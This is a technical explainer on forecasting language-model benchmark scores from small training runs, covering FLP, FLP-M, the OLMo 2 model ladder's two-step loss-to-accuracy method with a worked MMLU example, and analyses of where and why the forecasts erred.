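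Chen and colleagues compared FLP with three alternatives on the same models. A direct power law from compute to score did worse on every benchmark, but it was a weak baseline because it has no S-shape and used few informative data points. The formula from the GPT-4 report gave unstable forecasts on HumanEval and TriviaQA. Meta's two-step method also predicted the scores poorly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their smaller compute budgets and their lack of additional older models like Llama 2, which suggests that such models contributed a good deal to Meta's success.

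### FLP-M: separate losses for each domain

An average validation loss can hide the effects of a change in training data. If a developer replaces some code with general text, the loss on code may rise while the loss on general text falls. The average could stay the same even though the model has become worse at programming. Chen and colleagues therefore developed FLP-M, which predicts the loss in each of the five domains separately. Their formula for one domain simplifies to

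L(G, K) = s·(G + K)^a·G^b·K^c

G is the compute used on general text and K is the compute used on code. The researchers fitted the scale s and the exponents a, b and c for each domain. As written, the formula fails for a model trained without code, because K^c is then zero or infinite unless c is zero.

A small neural network converts the five losses into a benchmark score. Its hidden layer has three units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the losses and outputs zero if the result is negative. The score is a weighted sum of the three outputs. The network can therefore fit nonlinear relationships between the losses and the score, and the many intermediate checkpoints provide enough data to train it. In one comparison, it had a lower error than a linear function of the same losses on four of the six benchmarks, but a higher error on BBH and HumanEval.

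The small runs covered six sizes from 120 million to 1 billion parameters, each with six shares of code from 0 to 50%. Chen and colleagues added one model with 3 billion parameters and 30% code, for a total of 37 runs. They then forecast the scores of 3-billion-parameter models with the other five shares of code and a 7-billion-parameter model with 30%. The relative errors were within 10% on most benchmarks. On TriviaQA, they were between 20% and 30%, because scores rose from below 12 to above 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters and there were no models in between to show how they rose.

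These targets were easier to forecast than they may appear, because none differed in both size and data mixture from the largest model in the fit, which had 3 billion parameters. Five of the six were the same size as that model and differed only in their data. The sixth was larger, at 7 billion parameters, but had the same share of code.

FLP-M was still useful for choosing data. For models with 1 billion parameters, it predicted the best RACE score at 1% code and the best ARC-Challenge score at 22% code. Models trained with those shares each did better on the relevant benchmark than models trained with any of the six original mixtures. When the training mixture is fixed, however, plain FLP forecasts better, because the five losses then rise and fall almost together. Together they add little information, and the network can overfit.

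### Comparing the forecasts

| | Llama 3 | FLP | FLP-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate quantity | Task loss | Average validation loss | Validation loss in five domains |
| Small runs in the fit | One compute-optimal model per budget, plus Llama 2 models | 12 | 37 |
| Link from loss to score | Sigmoid | Straight line | Small neural network |
| Largest increase in compute | 3,800 times | 10 times | 5 times |
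| Benchmarks | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Stated accuracy | Slightly too low | Relative error within 5% (7B) and 10% (13B) | Relative error within 10% on most benchmarks |

FLP's stated margins are upper limits across all six benchmarks, but FLP-M's 10% excludes the benchmarks where it did worst. Both are relative errors from forecasts for a handful of models, so neither is a confidence interval for the next forecast.

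Task loss is closer to the benchmark than validation loss is, but it is useful only when the probability of a particular correct answer is informative. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* notes that the right intermediate quantity for such tests isn't obvious. Validation loss doesn't require a correct answer, so FLP could use it to cover HumanEval, but the forecast then depends on the choice of validation text.

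Later researchers changed both parts of these methods. Bhagia and colleagues kept Meta's task loss and sigmoid but replaced compute with N and D to forecast overtrained models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the idea of a learned link with a neural network that uses the losses on individual tokens and the accuracy a model has already reached. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The network needs accuracy from earlier in training, so researchers cannot use it to forecast a run that has not started.

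In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Apple's researchers questioned the need for an intermediate loss. Their direct forecasts had a mean relative error of about 2%, while two-step forecasts with a linear or logistic link had errors above 6%. They used task loss for both links, so they did not test FLP's combination of a linear link and validation loss.

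## How the OLMo 2 model ladder forecasts accuracy

OLMo 2 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the accuracy of two of them, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of 16 much smaller models. Like Meta in its forecast for Llama 3, they predict task loss from scale and then accuracy from task loss, but they use N and D as separate inputs. They published the fitted constants, so you can calculate a forecast by hand.

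### The 16 small models

The ladder has four model sizes, measured in parameters excluding the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. The researchers trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla amount of data (20 tokens per parameter).

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 3.8, 7.6, 19 and 38 billion | 0.5 million | 9.7 × 10^−4 | 7.8 × 10^19 for four runs |
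| 370M | 7.4, 15, 37 and 74 billion | 0.8 million | 7.8 × 10^−4 | 3.0 × 10^20 for four runs |
| 760M | 15, 30, 76 and 152 billion | 1.3 million | 6.1 × 10^−4 | 1.2 × 10^21 for four runs |
| 1.3B | 26, 51, 128 and 256 billion | 1.6 million | 5.2 × 10^−4 | 3.5 × 10^21 for four runs |
| 7B target | 3.95 trillion | 4.2 million | 3.0 × 10^−4 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 13B target | 5 trillion | 8.4 million | 9.0 × 10^−4 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

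The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, just under 1% of the compute for the two targets combined and 3.2% of the compute for the 7B model alone. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the four runs at 1.3 billion parameters account for more than two-thirds of the total. Forecasting the 13B target requires a long extrapolation, because it has 10 times as many parameters as the largest ladder run and used 20 times as many tokens, or about 200 times the compute.

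Smaller ladders used less compute but usually predicted less accurately. When Bhagia and colleagues kept only the lowest-compute runs, which totaled 0.1% of the 7B target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced the error on most benchmarks, but adding longer runs made little difference. This is a little surprising, because the 7B target was trained on about 28 times the Chinchilla amount of data. The researchers advise spreading a fixed amount of compute over a wider range of model sizes, while still training some models beyond the Chinchilla amount.

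### Matching the target's training recipe

The forecast assumes that the small models and the target differ only in parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D). If anything else differs, the constants fitted to the small models describe a different family of models from the target's.

Bhagia and colleagues gave every ladder run its own learning-rate schedule, ending when the run's data ended. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. OLMo 2's schedule raises it during a short warm-up and then lowers it along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. Loss drops as the learning rate comes down, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a finished run that used the same number of tokens. They therefore could not train each size once, on 10 times the Chinchilla amount, and treat earlier checkpoints as the shorter runs, which would have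 cut the ladder's compute by 44%.

The 7B model's training schedule covered 5 trillion tokens, but the main stage stopped at 3.9 trillion, when the learning rate was still too high. A forecast from small models that had finished their schedules would probably have been too optimistic, so the researchers trained the 7B model on 50 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak, and used the result as the target.

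The ladder and target models need the same data mix because the mix affects both steps of the prediction. A ladder trained with little mathematical text would have a different loss on mathematical questions at every size, and possibly a different accuracy at a given loss. The researchers trained every ladder model on the targets' data mix and evaluated the targets before annealing, a second training stage that the ladder models did not go through.

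The size term in the loss formula describes how loss changes as one architecture grows, and a different architecture could gain more or less from extra parameters. The ladder models' architecture is close to the targets' but not identical. Their feed-forward layers are 8 times the model's width, compared with 5.375 times for the 7B model and 4 times for the 13B model. The researchers also derived the ladder's learning rates, batch sizes and warm-up lengths from the 7B configuration. The 13B model's peak learning rate was three times the 7B model's, so the ladder resembles the 13B target less closely.

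### Step 1: from size and data to task loss

Bhagia and colleagues used eight benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, Social IQa (SIQA) and PIQA. All were in the ranked format, with five worked examples in the prompt. They left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because the ladder models' scores on them did not improve steadily.

The OLMo 2 model ladder fits the Chinchilla formula to task loss in bits per byte, with separate values of E, A, B, α and β for each benchmark. The fit uses only finished runs, which leaves 16 data points for five constants. One noisy checkpoint could skew the curve, so each data point is the average task loss over the last five checkpoints of a run. If the fluctuations between checkpoints were independent, averaging would reduce their standard deviation by a factor of √5, about 2.2.

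The fit minimises the Huber loss between the logarithms of predicted and measured loss. Using logarithms makes a 1% miss count equally at any level of loss. The Huber loss grows with the square of small misses but only in proportion to larger ones, which keeps one odd run from dominating the fit. The changeover is at a difference of 0.001, or a miss of about 0.1%. The researchers fitted A, B, α, β and E with the L-BFGS-B algorithm, optimising A and B as logarithms and keeping all five parameters non-negative.

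The formula fitted the ladder models with average relative errors between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. Its loss forecasts for the two target models were less accurate, off by an average of 5.2% for the 7B and 6.6% for the 13B.

### Step 2: from task loss to accuracy

The second formula is a sigmoid:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

With k positive, the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) rises from 0 to 1 as the loss rises. Accuracy falls as the loss rises, so a is negative. Accuracy approaches b at very low loss and a + b at very high loss. For MMLU, the fitted values are a = −0.74 and b = 1.00, so the curve falls from 100% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two limits, and k sets how steep the curve is there. An optimiser may instead return a = 0.74, k = −4.83 and b = 0.26 for MMLU, which gives the same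 curve.

This step can use intermediate checkpoints because Bhagia and colleagues observed that models of different sizes, at different stages of training, fell on roughly the same curve from loss to accuracy. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in the two shorter runs of each size, every 500 steps in the runs at 5 times the Chinchilla amount, and every 1,000 steps in the longest runs. Their step counts imply a total of about 1,550 checkpoints.

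Before fitting the curve, the researchers discarded the first 10% of each run, where the measurements are very noisy, leaving about 1,400 points. They replaced each loss and each accuracy with a moving average over five neighbouring checkpoints from the same run, and added one artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 1. They then fitted a, b, k and L₀ for each benchmark by non-linear least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in accuracy.

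The 1,400 points provide much less information than 1,400 separate models would, because they come from only 16 runs and neighbouring averages share most of their checkpoints. A close fit to them is therefore weak evidence that the curve remains accurate beyond the ladder.

The artificial point helps determine where the curve levels off. A model with zero loss gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so it should get every question right. The largest ladder model scored only about 36% on MMLU, so all the real data for that benchmark lie near the bottom of the curve. Without the artificial point, a sigmoid that levels off at 50% might fit almost as well as one that levels off at 100%.

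One point among 1,400 can have this much influence because least squares penalises large errors heavily. The MMLU curve is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points on the ladder data, so the squared errors add up to roughly 0.006. A curve that levelled off at 50% would add 0.25 at the artificial point alone. The fitted curve passes close to that point, giving an accuracy of 96.5% at zero loss.

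The point fixes only the top of the curve. The fitted L₀ for MMLU, where the curve is steepest, is 0.62 bits per byte, but the largest ladder model still had a loss of nearly 1.0. The location of the steepest part therefore depends on assuming that the true curve is a sigmoid. A good fit to small models cannot confirm that assumption. For example, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* includes a case in which a logistic link fitted better than a direct formula but extrapolated worse.

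Step 2 fails when the ladder models score at chance, as all 16 did in the letter format. Bhagia and colleagues therefore had to fit the MMLU curve to checkpoints of the target models themselves. For the 7B model, they used checkpoints from steps 170,000 to 450,000, the last of which is almost halfway through the run. They also needed a separate curve for each target. Because it requires these checkpoints, this approach can forecast the final accuracy of a run already under way but is of little help in deciding whether to start one.

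### A forecast for MMLU, worked by hand

For MMLU, the published constants give

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

The 7B target has 6.89 billion parameters (N), excluding embeddings, and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens (D). N^0.23 is about 183, so the size term is 38.07/183 = 0.208. D^0.24 is about 1,055, so the data term is 100.09/1,055 = 0.095. The predicted task loss is 0.45 + 0.208 + 0.095 = 0.753 bits per byte.

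The second formula for MMLU is

Acc(L) = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a loss of 0.753, the exponent is −4.83 × 0.133 = −0.642, and exp(−0.642) is 0.526. The accuracy is therefore 1.00 − 0.74/1.526 = 0.515, or 51.5%.

Bhagia and colleagues report a forecast of 48.4% for this model, which actually scored 49.0%. The 3-point difference between the hand calculation and the reported forecast almost certainly comes from rounding. The exponents printed as 0.23 and 0.24 could be as low as 0.225 and 0.235, which would raise the size and data terms by 12% and 16% respectively. This would add 0.04 to the loss and lower the forecast to about 48.4%. The rounded formula also gives only 0.94 for the largest ladder model, whose measured loss was nearly 1.0, so the discrepancy appears even without extrapolation. Anyone repeating the method should keep every digit of the fitted exponents.

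### How an error in the loss becomes an error in accuracy

To see how much a wrong loss matters, take the slope of the sigmoid. Write s for the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))). Differentiating the accuracy formula gives

dAcc/dL = a·k·s·(1 − s)

The slope is negative because a is negative. For a small loss error ΔL, the resulting error in accuracy is approximately

|ΔAcc| ≈ |a|·k·s·(1 − s)·|ΔL|

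The product s(1 − s) is largest when s is one-half, where it equals 1/4. This happens at L = L₀, the midpoint of the curve. It follows that

|ΔAcc| ≤ (|a|·k/4)·|ΔL|

The limit holds for loss errors of any size, since the slope is never steeper than |a|k/4. Suppose |a| = 0.75, k = 8 and the loss forecast is off by 0.04 bits per byte. The steepest slope is 0.75 × 8/4 = 1.5, so the accuracy forecast can be off by up to 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If the target's loss is 0.8, the loss error that causes this is only 5%.

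The fitted constants make some benchmarks far more sensitive than others:

| Benchmark | a | k | L₀ | b | Largest effect of a 0.01 loss error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.73 | 12.74 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.78 | 5.91 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | −0.60 | 7.16 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | −0.74 | 4.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.79 | 4.31 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
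| ARC-Easy | −0.65 | 4.13 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | −0.46 | 5.03 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.86 | 2.21 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Of the eight tasks, HellaSwag's accuracy forecast is the most sensitive to errors in predicted loss. It was accurate because the predicted loss for the 7B model was off by only 0.3%. If the predicted loss had been 5% higher, the forecast accuracy would have been about 6 points lower. CommonsenseQA's predicted loss was off by 11.7%, but its accuracy forecast missed by only 3.1 points.

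The formula covers only the error from step 1. The sigmoid can also give the wrong accuracy, even at the correct loss, and the two errors may cancel or add up. They added up on the two ARC benchmarks, which had the ladder's largest errors.

A developer can calculate the slope before training the target model, because it depends only on the fitted curve and the predicted loss. For MMLU, the slope at the 7B model's predicted loss is about 0.8. If the loss forecast could be off by 2%, or about 0.015 bits per byte, step 1 adds about 1.2 points to the accuracy forecast's margin of error.

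### Compute, C4 loss and the wrong answers

Bhagia and colleagues also tested other versions of the method on the same two targets. The first replaced N and D with compute alone, using the formula L(C) = E + A/C^α. It fitted the ladder less well on every benchmark, as expected from a formula with fewer constants. On MMLU, the error in the predicted loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7B model and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13B model.

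However, compute alone gave slightly lower loss errors when averaged over the eight benchmarks (4.4% and 5.9%, compared with 5.2% and 6.6% with N and D). Most of that advantage comes from ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. The case for using N and D is therefore mainly theoretical, though the results on MMLU and HellaSwag support it.

Two other versions changed the intermediate loss. One used validation loss on C4 web text. The other used a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. These are the relative errors in accuracy from the first version of the paper, with the 7B target first and the 13B target second:

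| Intermediate loss | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 1.3% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 2.5% | 16.9% / 17.5% | 5.9% / 6.1% |
| C4 validation loss | 2.2% / 5.0% | 4.5% / 5.7% | 1.4% / 3.9% | 3.0% / 5.4% |
| Loss over all options | 18.3% / 20.2% | 7.2% / 10.5% | 21.3% / 19.5% | 8.2% / 7.9% |

C4 loss had the lowest average error for both targets, but Bhagia and colleagues preferred task loss because it did better on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. They also argue that MMLU and HellaSwag give the fairest test of a method, since each has at least 10,000 questions and scores that fluctuate little between checkpoints. That argument is reasonable, but they compared the methods on the targets they were forecasting, which a developer can't do before training the target. Two targets with similar recipes are also too few to show which loss is better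 in general.

The poor results for the loss over all options are more surprising, because accuracy in the ranked format depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. To calculate this loss, the researchers used each option's negative loss as a score, converted the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and took the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability. On some benchmarks, the result tracked accuracy better than ordinary task loss did. But on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, step 1 forecasts of this loss were off by 4% to 5%, and step 2 magnified those errors.

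The second step is very sensitive to small changes in loss, as an invented example shows. If a model has the same loss on all four options, each gets a probability of 25%, and the loss over all options is 1.386 nats. If its loss is instead 0.8 bits per byte on the correct option and 0.9 on each of the others, the correct option's probability rises to 26.9%, and the loss over all options falls to 1.312 nats. If every question looked like this, accuracy would rise from 25% to 100% while the loss fell by only 5%. Real questions vary, so accuracy rises less steeply in practice, but a 4% to 5% error in the loss is still very large on this scale.

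Bhagia and colleagues also merged the two steps into a single function of N and D, but its predictions for the 7B model were worse than the two-step version's on half of the benchmarks.

### Later uses of the recipe

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reuses most of this method to compare training datasets. It introduces BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), which selects web documents that resemble benchmark questions. For each of 11 datasets, the researchers trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. They fitted the same Chinchilla formula to task loss and the same sigmoid to accuracy, with the same artificial point at zero loss. They switched MMLU from the letter format to the ranked one after the letter format gave an irregular curve.

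They changed the method by fitting the sigmoid only to finished models, which was possible with 53 runs per dataset. They also began the loss fit from a grid of starting values to avoid settling on a poor solution. To estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, they drew 53 runs at random from the original 53, allowing repeats, refitted the curves, and did this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives a confidence interval for the accuracy at any amount of compute. This interval reflects the scatter among the runs, but not the error that would arise if the sigmoid had the wrong shape beyond their range.

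The BETR paper also fitted a separate sigmoid for each dataset, because the accuracy at a given task loss changed with the source of the data and how strictly it was filtered. This is direct evidence that a ladder's data mix must match the target's. From the fitted curves, the paper estimated that BETR's data needed roughly half as much compute as the strongest alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Its comparisons extend to 10^22 FLOPs, less than twice the compute of its largest runs, so they depend much less on extrapolation than the OLMo 2 forecasts do.

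*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes another comparison of training data, which uses a simpler version of the method. This version predicts validation loss from compute, then converts the loss to accuracy with a logistic curve whose floor is fixed in advance. If a reference model, such as one with 1 billion parameters, has a reliable score, the fit can give that point extra weight.

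Benchmarks on which small models score near zero need a larger change to the method. In Delphi, a ladder built by the open language model project Marin, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, according to the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Marin therefore fits the sigmoid to an outside pool of models, much as Meta did with Llama 2. BETR's results suggest that this is risky, because models trained on other data may have a different accuracy at the same loss.

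van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested both versions on Delphi. They forecast scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and measured task loss on the worked solutions. The target used 10^23 FLOPs and scored 25.9%. When they fitted both steps to the small models alone, the sigmoid had only scores near zero to work with. It predicted almost zero for the target as well, an error of 16 to 24 points depending on how many models they included.

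Adding 11 outside models gave a good sigmoid fit, but the accuracy forecasts were still poor when the loss was extrapolated far. van Adrichem and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts to the target being near the steepest part of the curve. Their sigmoid runs from 0% to 100%, so at an accuracy of 25.9% the slope is already 77% of its maximum, and a small error in bits per byte causes a large error in accuracy. Their own method gives the small models part of the solution, or help from a stronger model, so that they score above zero. The version that uses a stronger model forecast the target's score to within 3 points from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs.

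## How large the ladder's errors were, and why

Bhagia and colleagues report predicting the accuracy of both OLMo 2 targets to within 2 points on four of the eight tasks they forecast: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. This is correct after rounding, as the HellaSwag forecast for the 13B model was off by 2.1 points. Errors on the other four tasks ranged from 3 to 11 points.

### Errors by task

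The table gives each prediction error in percentage points, with the relative error in brackets. The standard error shows how much chance affects the 7B model's score on a test of that length.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error (points) | Miss for the 7B model | Miss for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 (1.3%) | 0.3 (0.7%) |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 0.8 (1.0%) | 0.9 (1.1%) |
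| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 (1.4%) | 2.1 (2.5%) |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.1 | 1.2 (2.0%) | 1.7 (2.7%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 1.3 | 3.1 (4.2%) | 3.5 (4.7%) |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 (10.6%) | 3.7 (7.8%) |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.7 | 8.0 (9.4%) | 10.0 (11.4%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.4 | 10.4 (16.9%) | 11.1 (17.5%) |
| Average | | | 3.8 (5.9%) | 4.2 (6.1%) |

The average miss is about 1 point on the four tasks in the headline claim and about 7 points on the other tasks. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy account for roughly 60% of the total error. Without them, the average miss would be 2.0 points for both models.

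The errors are easier to judge against the improvement from the largest ladder model to the 7B target. On MMLU, the score rose from about 36% to 49.0%, and the forecast was off by 0.6 points on that 13-point improvement. On ARC-Challenge, the score rose from about 40% to 61.9%, but the forecast was 51.5%, which captured only about half of the improvement. The ARC-Easy forecast captured slightly less than half.

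### Extrapolation distance and the 32B model

The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The 7B target used about 80 times as much and the 13B target about 200 times as much, yet the average error rose only from 3.8 to 4.2 points. The gap in compute therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the errors.

For most tasks, the errors were also similar for both targets, as they would be if the fitted curves were wrong in the same way for both. The 16 forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

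Bhagia and colleagues then used the same ladder to forecast OLMo 2 32B, which was trained on 6 trillion tokens. Training took 1.15 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 590 times as much as the largest ladder run, and the whole ladder used 0.45% of the target's compute. The errors were larger overall and were again high on ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within 3 points.

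### Errors from each step

Bhagia and colleagues separated the errors of the two steps by putting the 7B model's measured task loss into the sigmoid instead of the predicted loss. Any error that remains comes from step 2.

The table shows the relative errors for the 7B model, including those on BoolQ and WinoGrande, which the researchers left out of the main forecasts. Loss noise is the standard deviation of the task loss over the last 10 checkpoints of the largest ladder run.

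| Benchmark | Loss noise (bits per byte) | Step 1: error in loss | Step 2: error in accuracy, given the true loss | Both steps: error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.0115 | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
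| MMLU | 0.0026 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Both steps worked well on MMLU and HellaSwag. On OpenBookQA, step 2 caused most of the error. The forecast would have missed by about 4 points even with the true loss. On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid alone would have made the forecast 4.7 points too low, and the overestimated loss lowered it by another 5.7 points.

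On four of the ten tasks, the errors from the two steps partly cancelled, most of all on WinoGrande. With the true loss, the accuracy forecast for WinoGrande would have been off by 23.7%. The predicted loss was off by 4.5% in a direction that happened to offset much of that error, so the final error was 8.9%.

The same thing happened on BoolQ, PIQA and Social IQa, so perfecting only the loss forecast would have made four of these ten accuracy forecasts worse. PIQA and Social IQa are among the four tasks in the headline claim. On Social IQa, the error would have grown from 1.2 points to nearly 3. A small final error therefore doesn't prove that both steps worked.

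### Why the ARC forecasts were too low

The published constants show what went wrong with step 1 on ARC-Easy:

L(N, D) = 0.56 + 79,412/N^0.66 + 3,958/D^0.42

For the 7B model, the formula adds a size term of 0.026 and a data term of 0.020 to an irreducible loss of 0.56, giving a predicted loss of about 0.61 bits per byte. This was 13.3% too high, which puts the measured loss at about 0.54. That is below the irreducible loss, so with these constants the formula could not have predicted it for a model of any size.

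The likely cause is that 16 small runs cannot determine five constants precisely. A high floor with a fast-shrinking size term can fit the ladder about as well as a low floor with a slow-shrinking one, and the difference only becomes clear at larger scales. The exponents on N are 0.66 for ARC-Easy and 0.79 for ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.23 for MMLU, so the two ARC formulas predict little further gain from a larger model.

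The version that used compute alone, with only three constants, predicted the 7B model's loss with an error of 5.3% instead of 13.3% on ARC-Easy and 2.4% instead of 7.0% on ARC-Challenge.

Better loss forecasts did not fully correct the accuracy forecasts. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) forecast the 13B model again with an expanded set of ladder models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. Their loss errors fell to about 3% on both ARC benchmarks, from 9.4% and 16.0%, but their accuracy forecasts missed by 8.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.1 on ARC-Easy.

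On ARC-Challenge, the remaining loss error was about 0.02 bits per byte. Even where the original sigmoid is steepest, an error of that size could shift the predicted accuracy by at most about 2.5 points, so most of the 8.4-point miss must come from step 2.

The new forecasts also show how much the error on a single task can vary between fits. The average error over the same eight tasks fell from 4.2 to 2.7 points. The error fell from 2.1 to 0.3 points on HellaSwag and from 3.5 to 0.6 on CommonsenseQA, but rose from 0.3 to 1.7 on MMLU. The original MMLU forecast was probably accurate partly by luck. ARC-Challenge had the largest error of the eight both times.

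### Test-set size

If a model has a true accuracy of p and a test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). OpenBookQA has 500 questions and the 7B model scored about 49%, so the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The model had almost the same accuracy on MMLU, but MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error is only 0.4 points.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's true accuracy would miss its OpenBookQA score by more than 4.4 points about one time in 20. The 13B model's miss of 3.7 points is within that margin, and the 7B model's miss of 5.2 is just outside it. For the 7B model, the misses on MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa are all less than 1.5 standard errors, so there was little room for improvement. Its misses on ARC-Challenge (more than 7 standard errors) and ARC-Easy (about 11) are too large to be explained by the tests being short.

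This calculation probably overstates the effect of test length, because the ladder models answered the same questions as the target models. If OpenBookQA's 500 questions happen to be unusually hard, the ladder models' scores are lower too, so the fitted curve already reflects this.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest larger tests as one way to make tasks more predictable. Heineman and colleagues examined the effect of test size by scoring models on random samples of questions from six benchmarks. All six became more reliable as the samples grew to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that.

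Their largest test had 33,000 questions, which they generated with AutoBencher, a method that uses a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles. Scores on this test fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC-Easy. Adding questions reduces the sampling error, but not the variation caused by changes in the model between checkpoints.

### Checkpoint noise

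Over the last 10 checkpoints of the largest ladder run, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on MMLU, 0.4 on ARC-Challenge and nearly 1 on OpenBookQA. The prediction error for the 7B model on ARC-Challenge was 26 times the standard deviation, so random fluctuation in the score cannot directly explain it. Noise could still cause errors indirectly by distorting the curves that the researchers fit to the ladder results.

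Bhagia and colleagues argue that noisy tasks are harder to forecast. They report a correlation of 0.82 between loss noise and the step 2 error for the 7B model across the ten tasks in the table above. Recalculating from the table gives the same result, but the correlation depends almost entirely on WinoGrande, which has the most noise and by far the largest error.

These ten tasks are weak evidence that noise predicts forecast error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation over the other nine is only 0.33. If noise and error were unrelated, nine tasks would show a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time. Across all ten tasks, using the error from both steps instead of the step 2 error also lowers the correlation, to 0.32. CommonsenseQA has the third-highest loss noise but a step 2 error of only 1.0%.

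*Signal and Noise* provides a larger test, with 30 tasks. Heineman and colleagues measured noise as the standard deviation of the 13B model's score over its last 30 checkpoints, divided by the average score. They chose this measure because it requires no extra training and closely tracked the variation between runs with different random starting weights or a different order of training data. Noise had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast's relative error, so it accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks.

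Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers divided both noise and error by the model's score, and a low score inflates both. On Minerva MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the forecast missed by 1.1 points, but the relative error was 15.3% because the model scored about 7%. On ARC-Easy, a miss of 5.1 points was a relative error of 5.9%.

Heineman and colleagues also tested the effect of noise directly by averaging the last five checkpoints of each ladder run instead of using only the final one. The forecasts improved on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 4.1 to 2.5 points on BoolQ and from 7.5 to 3.9 on GSM8K, but barely changed on ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. Checkpoint noise therefore seems to explain a good part of the error on BoolQ and GSM8K, but not on the two ARC benchmarks, where the fitted curves are systematically wrong.

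Noise in the target model's score limits how accurate any forecast can be. On Social IQa, the 13B model's score had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points over its last 30 checkpoints, and the new forecast missed by 0.5 points. If training had stopped a little earlier or later, the miss could easily have been twice as large.

The same experiments show that the original eight tasks were relatively easy to forecast. On two harder benchmarks, BBH and DROP, the forecasts missed by 33 and 35 points. Predicting the 13B model's task loss instead of its score gave a lower relative error on 73% of the benchmarks. For MBPP, a set of Python problems, the relative error was 1.0% for the loss and 23.6% for the score when the ladder stopped at about 1 billion parameters. But developers still have to convert the loss into a score to predict how many problems the model will solve.

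### Forecasting scores and choosing training data

Developers often run small experiments to decide which dataset to use for a large model. The forecasts then only have to rank the datasets correctly. If every forecast were 5 points too low, the best dataset would still rank first.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether scaling laws help with this choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with 100 training tokens per parameter. Across all pairs of datasets, they counted how often a method picked the dataset that gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. They scored models by their average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the ranked format.

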